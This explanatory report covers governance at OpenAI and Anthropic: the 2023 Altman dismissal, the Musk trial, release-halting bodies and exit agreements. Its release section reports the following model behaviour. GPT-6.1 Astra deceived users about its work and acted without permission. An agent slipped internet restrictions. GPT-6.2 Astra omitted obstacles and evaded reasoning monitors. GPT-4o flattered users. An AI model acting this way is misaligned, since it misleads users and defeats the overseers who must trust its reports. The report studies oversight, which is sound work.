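Sutskever testified on October 1, 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that the independent directors asked him to collect screenshots after he described his concerns to them. He then sent them a 52-page memo alleging "a consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He had considered removing Altman for at least a year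 but had thought it impossible until enough of Altman's allies left the board.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The memo also repeated two claims she had made to Sutskever, that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour and that Brockman had in effect been fired from another company. Sutskever checked neither claim with the people concerned.

One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about the deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever said that he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. In hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said that the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

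Sutskever had interests on both sides. He had founded a competing company, but he still held a stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. His admissions about the memo are more persuasive because they weaken a case he had made himself.

At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said there was no single cause (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) describes a former director's testimony about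 a wider culture of dishonesty.

These witnesses partly support each other but are not fully independent. Sutskever relied on Murati for much of what he told the directors, so his memo adds little to her testimony about incidents he did not see. Toner based her complaint about ChatGPT on her own knowledge of what the board had been told.

Altman rejected the accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, adding that he felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider). He said he had come back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice).

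The court never decided who was right. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims it covered (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors' instructions were to skip the remaining questions after that finding, including whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. A Chinese-language review of the case on the legal site Mondaq reports that Musk then asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. As of August, he had neither received that judgment nor filed an appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over competition between chatbots, and trial is due in March 2027 (Infobae's *Un juez fijó para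 marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026)).

### Why legal control was not enough

The board had the authority to replace OpenAI's chief executive, but it needed employees to stay. An employee who threatens to resign alone risks a great deal. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees made the threat together, and they could apparently have taken jobs at Microsoft. This removed most of the risk for each employee and left the board at risk of losing nearly all the company's staff.

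Employees also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. Aprill and colleagues remark that the staff letter might have meant more if its signatories had not hoped to profit from a company worth more than $80 billion. Some employees presumably had other motives, such as admiration for Altman or a wish to keep their work from falling apart. Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, another signature was weak evidence of what the signer believed.

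The cap on profits did little to reduce investor pressure, because an investor who may still receive up to 100 times the original stake has nearly as much reason to protect it as an investor with no cap. Investors had signed agreements stating that they might lose everything, but some still pressed for Altman's return.

Microsoft had a different kind of power because it supplied both money and computing. Its $10 billion investment came partly as computing credits. Musk alleges in his remaining antitrust claims that OpenAI had to get its computing exclusively from Microsoft. If so, a board that kept OpenAI's trained models but fell out with Microsoft would have had trouble running them. It is unclear how much this mattered to the directors, since the job offers alone could have left OpenAI without staff.

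The board still had the legal right to refuse. Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her remark drew criticism, but the documents give it some support, since they put the mission ahead of the company's profits and investors' stakes. A charity set up to make AI safe might reasonably prefer to close a company that had become dangerous.

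If the directors had refused, the researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued similar work there, with no nonprofit board above them. So the directors' duty to the mission, which was supposed to let them ignore investors, also gave them a reason to give in. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 it "definitely" would not have.

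The directors looked for another solution. Sutskever testified that they held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more favourable, Toner most of all, though he was not sure who had proposed it. A merger was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Employees who wanted Altman back probably would not have stayed to work for a competitor's managers either.

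The law could not have helped the board in time either. Delaware's attorney general can act to protect a charity's assets and purposes, but Aprill and colleagues describe the state as "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits. Even a determined regulator would have needed weeks or months to act, and the directors faced losing nearly all their staff within days.

### Whether better preparation would have changed the result

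Another explanation is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. There is good evidence that they were poorly prepared. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He worked with the employees every day but had not expected them to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement.

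His memo had suggested several people for the board to interview. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. Better-prepared directors might have taken statements from those people, found a successor who would continue to support them, and given employees two or three documented examples of what Altman had done. The board instead appointed Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but by Sunday was reportedly trying to rehire him.

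Some of these steps would have been risky. If the directors had interviewed more executives or called Microsoft, Altman might have found out and organised his defence before they could vote, and losing any one of their four votes would have ended the attempt. A detailed public accusation could have exposed the executives who had complained in confidence, or led to a defamation suit. But the secrecy left the directors with few allies when the news came out.

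The behaviour of the best-informed people suggests that a fuller explanation would not have been enough. Sutskever, who had written the memo, signed the letter three days after the dismissal. Murati, who had provided the screenshots, also changed sides. Both knew more than the board's public statement said, so its brevity can't have been their reason. They had seen that the company might collapse because of the job offers and the staff's willingness to leave. However, employees who knew only the statement might have been slower to sign if the board had explained itself on the Friday, and a less united staff would have given the directors more time.

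Poor preparation therefore probably made the board's defeat faster and more complete. A careful board might have won, but it would have needed to persuade much of the staff and at least keep Microsoft neutral. OpenAI's structure gave it no power to compel either. The board's legal authority would have worked best against a chief executive whom employees and investors were already willing to lose.

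### What happened to the directors

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and all four directors faced heavy public criticism. Whether this was retaliation depends on how broadly one uses the word. The campaign group Public Citizen argued in a letter to California's attorney general that the board seemed to have been replaced because it had tried to do its job, which would make the change of directors a punishment for oversight. Musk's lawyer pressed Altman in court about his conditions for returning, which the lawyer said had included removing the old board.

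But the directors had used their power openly and negotiated their departure after losing the dispute. People who had just seen a dismissal nearly destroy the company could want new directors without wanting to punish anyone. D'Angelo also voted for the removal and kept his seat, which would be odd if the aim had been to punish everyone who voted for it. The independent directors had no equity that the company could threaten to take away, and they were not employees who lost their jobs after reporting a concern. People in public roles also normally face criticism for decisions this important, even when much of it is unfair.

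Sutskever's case is less clear because he was an employee as well as a director. Altman wrote in November 2023 that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped they would keep working together. Sutskever left in May 2024. He testified that he had a big new idea that suited a new company better, and he did not say that anyone had forced him out.

Two earlier episodes are closer to the usual meaning of retaliation. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper arguing that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and had at one point supported it. If Altman wanted her out because she had criticised the company's conduct, that would fit the definition of retaliation used here. But companies can reasonably object when a director publicly praises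 a competitor. Sutskever remembered the paper doing so and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate". Toner was still on the board when it voted to remove Altman a few weeks later.

The other episode concerns Murati. In a section titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", Sutskever's memo named Diane Yoon, a colleague who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman. Sutskever never asked Yoon what had happened. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to her or the other people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him.

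## Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic now

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The decision is a rare public case of a frontier developer giving up a model because of its own safety tests. It differs from the directors' dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which was not an attempt to block a product.

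### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which reprints the Wall Street Journal's report. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks without help, but it was more likely than its predecessor to deceive users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

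Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and safety. Developers train models to persist because a model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. But if a user asks a persistent model to reconcile two sets of accounts and the password to one has expired, the model may look for another way into the files. This is useful if the user would have agreed to it, but otherwise it is a break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, but Jain said it did not meet the company's bar for safety.

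The Journal's report attributes the decision to "the company" and names no person or committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes every final decision about deployment, so formally the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. The Safety Advisory Group's part is less clear. The group reviews models for dangerous abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. The findings that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra concerned honesty and staying within instructions, which are not among these, though the framework does treat deception as a sign that safeguards against a misbehaving model may be inadequate.

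The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it one day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often launched products and competes with Anthropic for customers. The next Astra model came out seven weeks later, on November 17. But OpenAI still had a strong product to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is easier for a company to skip an update when its current model is less than four weeks old than to hold back a model it needs in order to catch up.

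OpenAI's pauses in training may have set it back more, since they delay every model that depends on the training. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the first Astra model, and it stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. New monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

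In September OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models, after an AI agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

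None of these steps kept a dangerous ability off the market for long. GPT-6 Astra went on sale less than four weeks after the August warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI justified the release by saying it had greatly strengthened the protections against harmful use. The Preparedness Framework allows this because it makes a release depend on the safeguards as well as the ability. But in the April 2025 version, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, when it may already have had such a model.

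GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, was not clearly more honest than earlier models. OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives it scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the new model, or other improvements may have outweighed it. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because "the bar" that Jain described is a judgement, not a published score.

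### The GPT-4o update

Seventeen months earlier, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite its testers' doubts. Users soon found the new version sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

In a public account that May, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its review. The update did well in automated tests, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision. The sycophancy came partly from a training signal that OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up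 and thumbs-down ratings. Because people tend to reward agreement, the favourable results partly reflected the model's sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is consistent with that promise but does not really test it, because by then the testers had poor scores. A better test would be a case where the scores were good but experienced testers were still uneasy.

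The GPT-4o episode also shows why the power to halt a release matters most before a model is released. OpenAI could withdraw the update, but hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT at the time. A company can correct flattery after three days, but withdrawing a model that has already helped someone break into a hospital's network does not undo the damage.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed at OpenAI

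OpenAI's management made the decision in both cases. The bodies that could overrule management got most of their current powers, or at least written confirmation of them, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, was for an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out that the plan's separate nonprofit would do charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, and both objected to the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI's charter names all of humanity as its beneficiary.

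After a review of more than a year, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar terms in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025).

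The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or give other shareholders a vote on directors. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. Its board can also choose to give up the Class N shares altogether.

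Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, though its failure supports a weaker version of Weissman's argument. The dismissal failed because employees threatened to leave together. The new agreements specify who may appoint directors, but they do not prevent employees from making that threat again.

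Another weakness is that the Foundation's board, which supervises the company, can consist largely of the company's directors. The agreements require only two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to meet that requirement. California's response was to have the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers train the shared directors each year on their duty to the mission.

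### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is the strongest formal check on a release. It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. Under a contract between the Foundation and the company, the committee has "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions, according to the California agreement.

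Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024. Under the agreements, the chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receive everything its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. In late 2025 the committee had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. Altman had left it in 2024. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had, such as asking the company to delay a release until it took certain precautions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*).

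Formally, the committee has good access to information, but the chair is mostly entitled to see what the directors receive. If executives leave a worrying test result out of the board's papers, the chair may never see it. Helen Toner said in May 2024 that the old board had a similar problem because Altman gave it inaccurate information about safety processes. The committee can avoid this by talking to the staff who do the testing. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can demand reports from management, and any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material.

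Neither agreement gives the members secure seats. The California agreement names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it sets no term and does not bar the Foundation's board from replacing him. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before a change in the committee's members.

The Safety Advisory Group, which reports to management, has much less protection. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by refusing to finish its work. OpenAI presumably made this rule because a model in use may need an urgent fix, but the rule also allows the leaders to launch a model while the advisers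 still want more tests.

To see how these powers interact, suppose the advisory group wants another month to test a new model, a competitor has just released a better one, and the chief executive decides to launch on Friday.

1. The advisory group can put its objection in writing, but it cannot stop the launch.
2. If Kolter learns of the objection in time, the committee can order a delay. The company is contractually bound to obey.
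3. If the company launches anyway, the Foundation's board can remove the company's directors and appoint others, who can dismiss the chief executive.
4. The attorney general of California can ask a court in San Francisco to enforce the agreement.

The second step matters most because it can take effect before Friday. The third would repeat the confrontation of 2023. The fourth would probably take months, but the possibility of a lawsuit makes it riskier for the company to ignore the committee. The 2023 board had no such agreement to support it. Bonta's office also meets senior company staff every quarter, so it can learn of a dispute without relying on press reports.

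The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer, like the competitor in this example, releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the adjustment, and it must remain more careful than the other developer. The argument for this rule is that strict safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous model is freely available. But when several companies adopt similar rules, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them, as Armstrong and colleagues' race model describes.

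### OpenAI's reorganised safety teams

All these bodies rely on staff to find the dangers. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams that do so.

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that worked on controlling future AI. OpenAI dissolved the team when they left in May 2024. The AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A third team, Mission Alignment, had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission. This was a different job from Superalignment's, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes Mission Alignment as its successor. OpenAI moved the seven employees to other teams early in 2026 and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist" (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*).

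The change in July 2026 affected releases more directly. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and OpenAI placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who became vice-president of research and safety. Jain took over Heidecke's job, at first temporarily. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

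Later that summer the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts different people now handle different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on self-improving AI.

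Chen's argument has some merit. A separate safety team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, when acting on a serious objection would mean discarding months of work. Researchers who work beside the training staff understand the model better and can find a problem earlier, when it is easier to fix. This has mattered more since the summer's escapes from test environments.

The objection is that such researchers depend on the people they may need to oppose. If the same executive is responsible for both research progress and safety, that executive may settle a disagreement between the two without it reaching the chief executive or the board. And when the work is divided by subject, it can be unclear who should object to a model that is slightly worrying in several ways.

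The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is evidence for OpenAI's side, since it came two months after the merger and Jain, who worked within the new structure, defended it publicly. But one case is not enough to judge how often the new arrangement lets a doubtful model through, because objections that fail inside the company usually don't become public. The earlier reorganisations also don't prove that OpenAI was removing critics. Two of the teams closed when their leaders left, and most of the staff involved seem to have kept their jobs. But it is hard for a team to gain the standing to oppose a launch if it lasts only a year or two.

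### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, deals with the same problem through who elects its directors. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect part of its board, and that September it published an outline of the terms. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors. This power was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised money, so that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

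The first five trustees were:

- Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, the head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher
- Zach Robinson, the head of Effective Altruism's US umbrella charity

Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Later appointees included Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank, in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Most of these trustees know more about public policy and running institutions than about training AI, so they depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret a technical warning.

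The trust has used its power to elect directors, choosing Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said directors chosen by the trust then made up a majority of the board.

Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a release themselves. Under the October 2024 version of the company's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and the board consulted the trust about changes to the policy. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they could urge the directors to intervene, or they could replace some of the directors. The new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This process would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following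 week, but an executive who knows that the trust can replace most of the board has a reason to listen to the trustees earlier.

The trust's main weakness is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can alter it and its powers without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions. Most changes otherwise need the trustees' agreement, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic included the provisions because the arrangement was an experiment and might go wrong, for instance if the trustees became unreasonable. A self-selecting group that nobody could remove would be a strange body to put in charge of a large company. But stockholders would be most tempted to use the provisions when the trustees were blocking something profitable, which is when the trust is supposed to matter.

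Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The listing does not in itself take away the trust's right to elect directors, but investors can now see every day what a delay costs them, and employees can follow the value of their own shares just as closely. The listing also makes some attempts to weaken the trust harder to hide. A listed US company must file public documents before a stockholder vote on its charter and report a director's departure within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement. If OpenAI had been listed in November 2023, it could not have left the public guessing for so long, though a brief and vague description might have met the rule.

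Listing also makes it easier for investors to sue. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. In a private company, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over that balance. In a listed company, stockholders who together own $2 million worth of shares can also sue, even if that is less than 2%. Two percent of Anthropic is worth billions of dollars, so its listing lets far more investors sue. They might argue that the directors took too little care over safety, or that they gave up too much profit. Either suit would be hard to win, because Delaware courts generally leave the balance to disinterested directors who make an informed decision. OpenAI's directors have clearer instructions, since they are not allowed to consider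 stockholders' profits at all on safety questions.

### How the bodies compare

A body meant to stop dangerous releases must learn of the danger, judge it without a personal stake in the launch, have the authority to halt the launch, and keep its position afterwards. The table applies these four tests to the formal arrangements at both companies.

| Body | Information | Independence | Power to halt | Protection from removal |
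|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Strong: reviews the evidence on each model | Weak: management appoints it | None: it only advises | Weak: one-year terms |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Fairly strong, but depends partly on management | Fairly strong: the chair is outside the company's board | Strong | Moderate: the Foundation's board can replace members |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Fairly strong: shares directors with the company | Moderate, for the same reason | Strong through the committee, otherwise slow | Strong against investors, weaker against a staff revolt |
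| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Moderate: trustees rely on others for technical advice | Strong: no financial stake | Indirect: it can replace directors | Moderate: a stockholder supermajority can change the trust |

On paper, OpenAI's committee comes closest to passing all four tests, and Anthropic has no outside body with comparable power over a single release. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of their company than the Foundation's directors are of OpenAI, because no trustee has to supervise a business while also sitting on its board. The committee's power is more useful for stopping one bad launch, but the power to choose most of a company's directors may matter more if the danger is that the whole company gradually becomes careless.

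As far as is known, only management has stopped or delayed training or a release. OpenAI's leaders slowed the first Astra model, paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. According to InfoCom, Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Toner called OpenAI's September decision a good one but asked whether the public could trust any of these companies to weigh risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck" (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026)).

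There is no public record of OpenAI's committee halting a release against management's wishes, or of Anthropic's trust removing a director. The committee may have privately forced a delay, and executives may have dropped a plan because they expected the committee to object. Confidentiality probably makes executives more willing to bring the committee bad news, but it also prevents a safety researcher who is deciding whether to raise a concern there from finding out whether the committee has ever acted on one.

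## OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Until May 2024, resigning from OpenAI to criticise it publicly could be very expensive, because the company's exit agreements tied employees' vested equity to a lifetime ban on criticising it.

### How the agreements worked

OpenAI's staff often receive most of their pay as equity, in the form of units. Because the company is private, they can usually sell only when it organises a sale, called a tender offer. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit terms on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, and Vox published the underlying documents five days later. Someone leaving with $2 million in vested units could expect roughly this:

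1. She receives a letter saying that she must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her units.
2. The release does more than stop her from suing. It forbids her to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life, or even to acknowledge that the agreement exists.
3. She may have only a week to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
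4. If she finds a lawyer and still refuses, the threat may change. OpenAI told one such person that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. She would still own her units but might never be able to sell them.

Companies that want a departing employee's silence usually offer extra severance pay in exchange. OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned, which Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called "egregious and unusual". The 60-day rule was in the founding documents of the holding company that handled the equity, so OpenAI could have argued that employees had accepted the condition along with the units. Those documents also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could sell.

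The secrecy also meant that if a former employee went on to test OpenAI's models or advise a government and never criticised the company, outsiders could not tell whether she approved of it or had signed the agreement.

People also disagreed about how much the promise covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates such agreements to 2017 or earlier and interprets them as banning any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. Under that interpretation, a former employee who lobbied for stricter AI laws could be in breach. That seems too broad, since disparaging a company ordinarily means speaking badly of it, but few people would want to risk most of their savings to test the point in court.

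### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He says Altman claimed to agree but little changed, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

He valued the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali and colleagues put it at nearly $2 million. He estimated, in an online discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. By his figures, the family would have had at most about $300,000 left.

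Even after refusing, he was bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI but could not publish its internal test results. He had risked most of his family's wealth to keep the option of criticising the company later, and he wrote that he did not yet know what he would want to say.

### What Altman knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. People close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. On May 18 Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

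The documents made these statements harder to believe. Altman's signature appears three times on the holding company's founding documents, dated April 10, 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read every clause, since chief executives often sign long papers drafted by their lawyers. It is harder to believe that Kwon was unaware of the terms, because the letter he signed was about what a departing employee had to do to keep their equity.

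Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an April 2025 court declaration, saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025). The declaration accompanied a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is some reason for caution. No court has decided whether Altman knew.

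### The release of former staff

On May 22 OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones. The next day it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That promise covered Kokotajlo, so he did not have to give up his equity after all.

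OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are probably the most likely to have negotiated such clauses, and they may also know the most. OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This was vaguer and weaker than its promise about cancellation, although being unable to sell could hurt a former employee almost as much as losing the units.

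### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

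The signatories argued that companies know far more than the public about their models' dangers and have little duty to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
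2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

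OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A hotline is useful for problems that senior managers do not know about, but it helps much less when they know and have decided to launch anyway, because the complaint goes back to the organisation that made the decision. The letter's second principle therefore included recipients outside the company.

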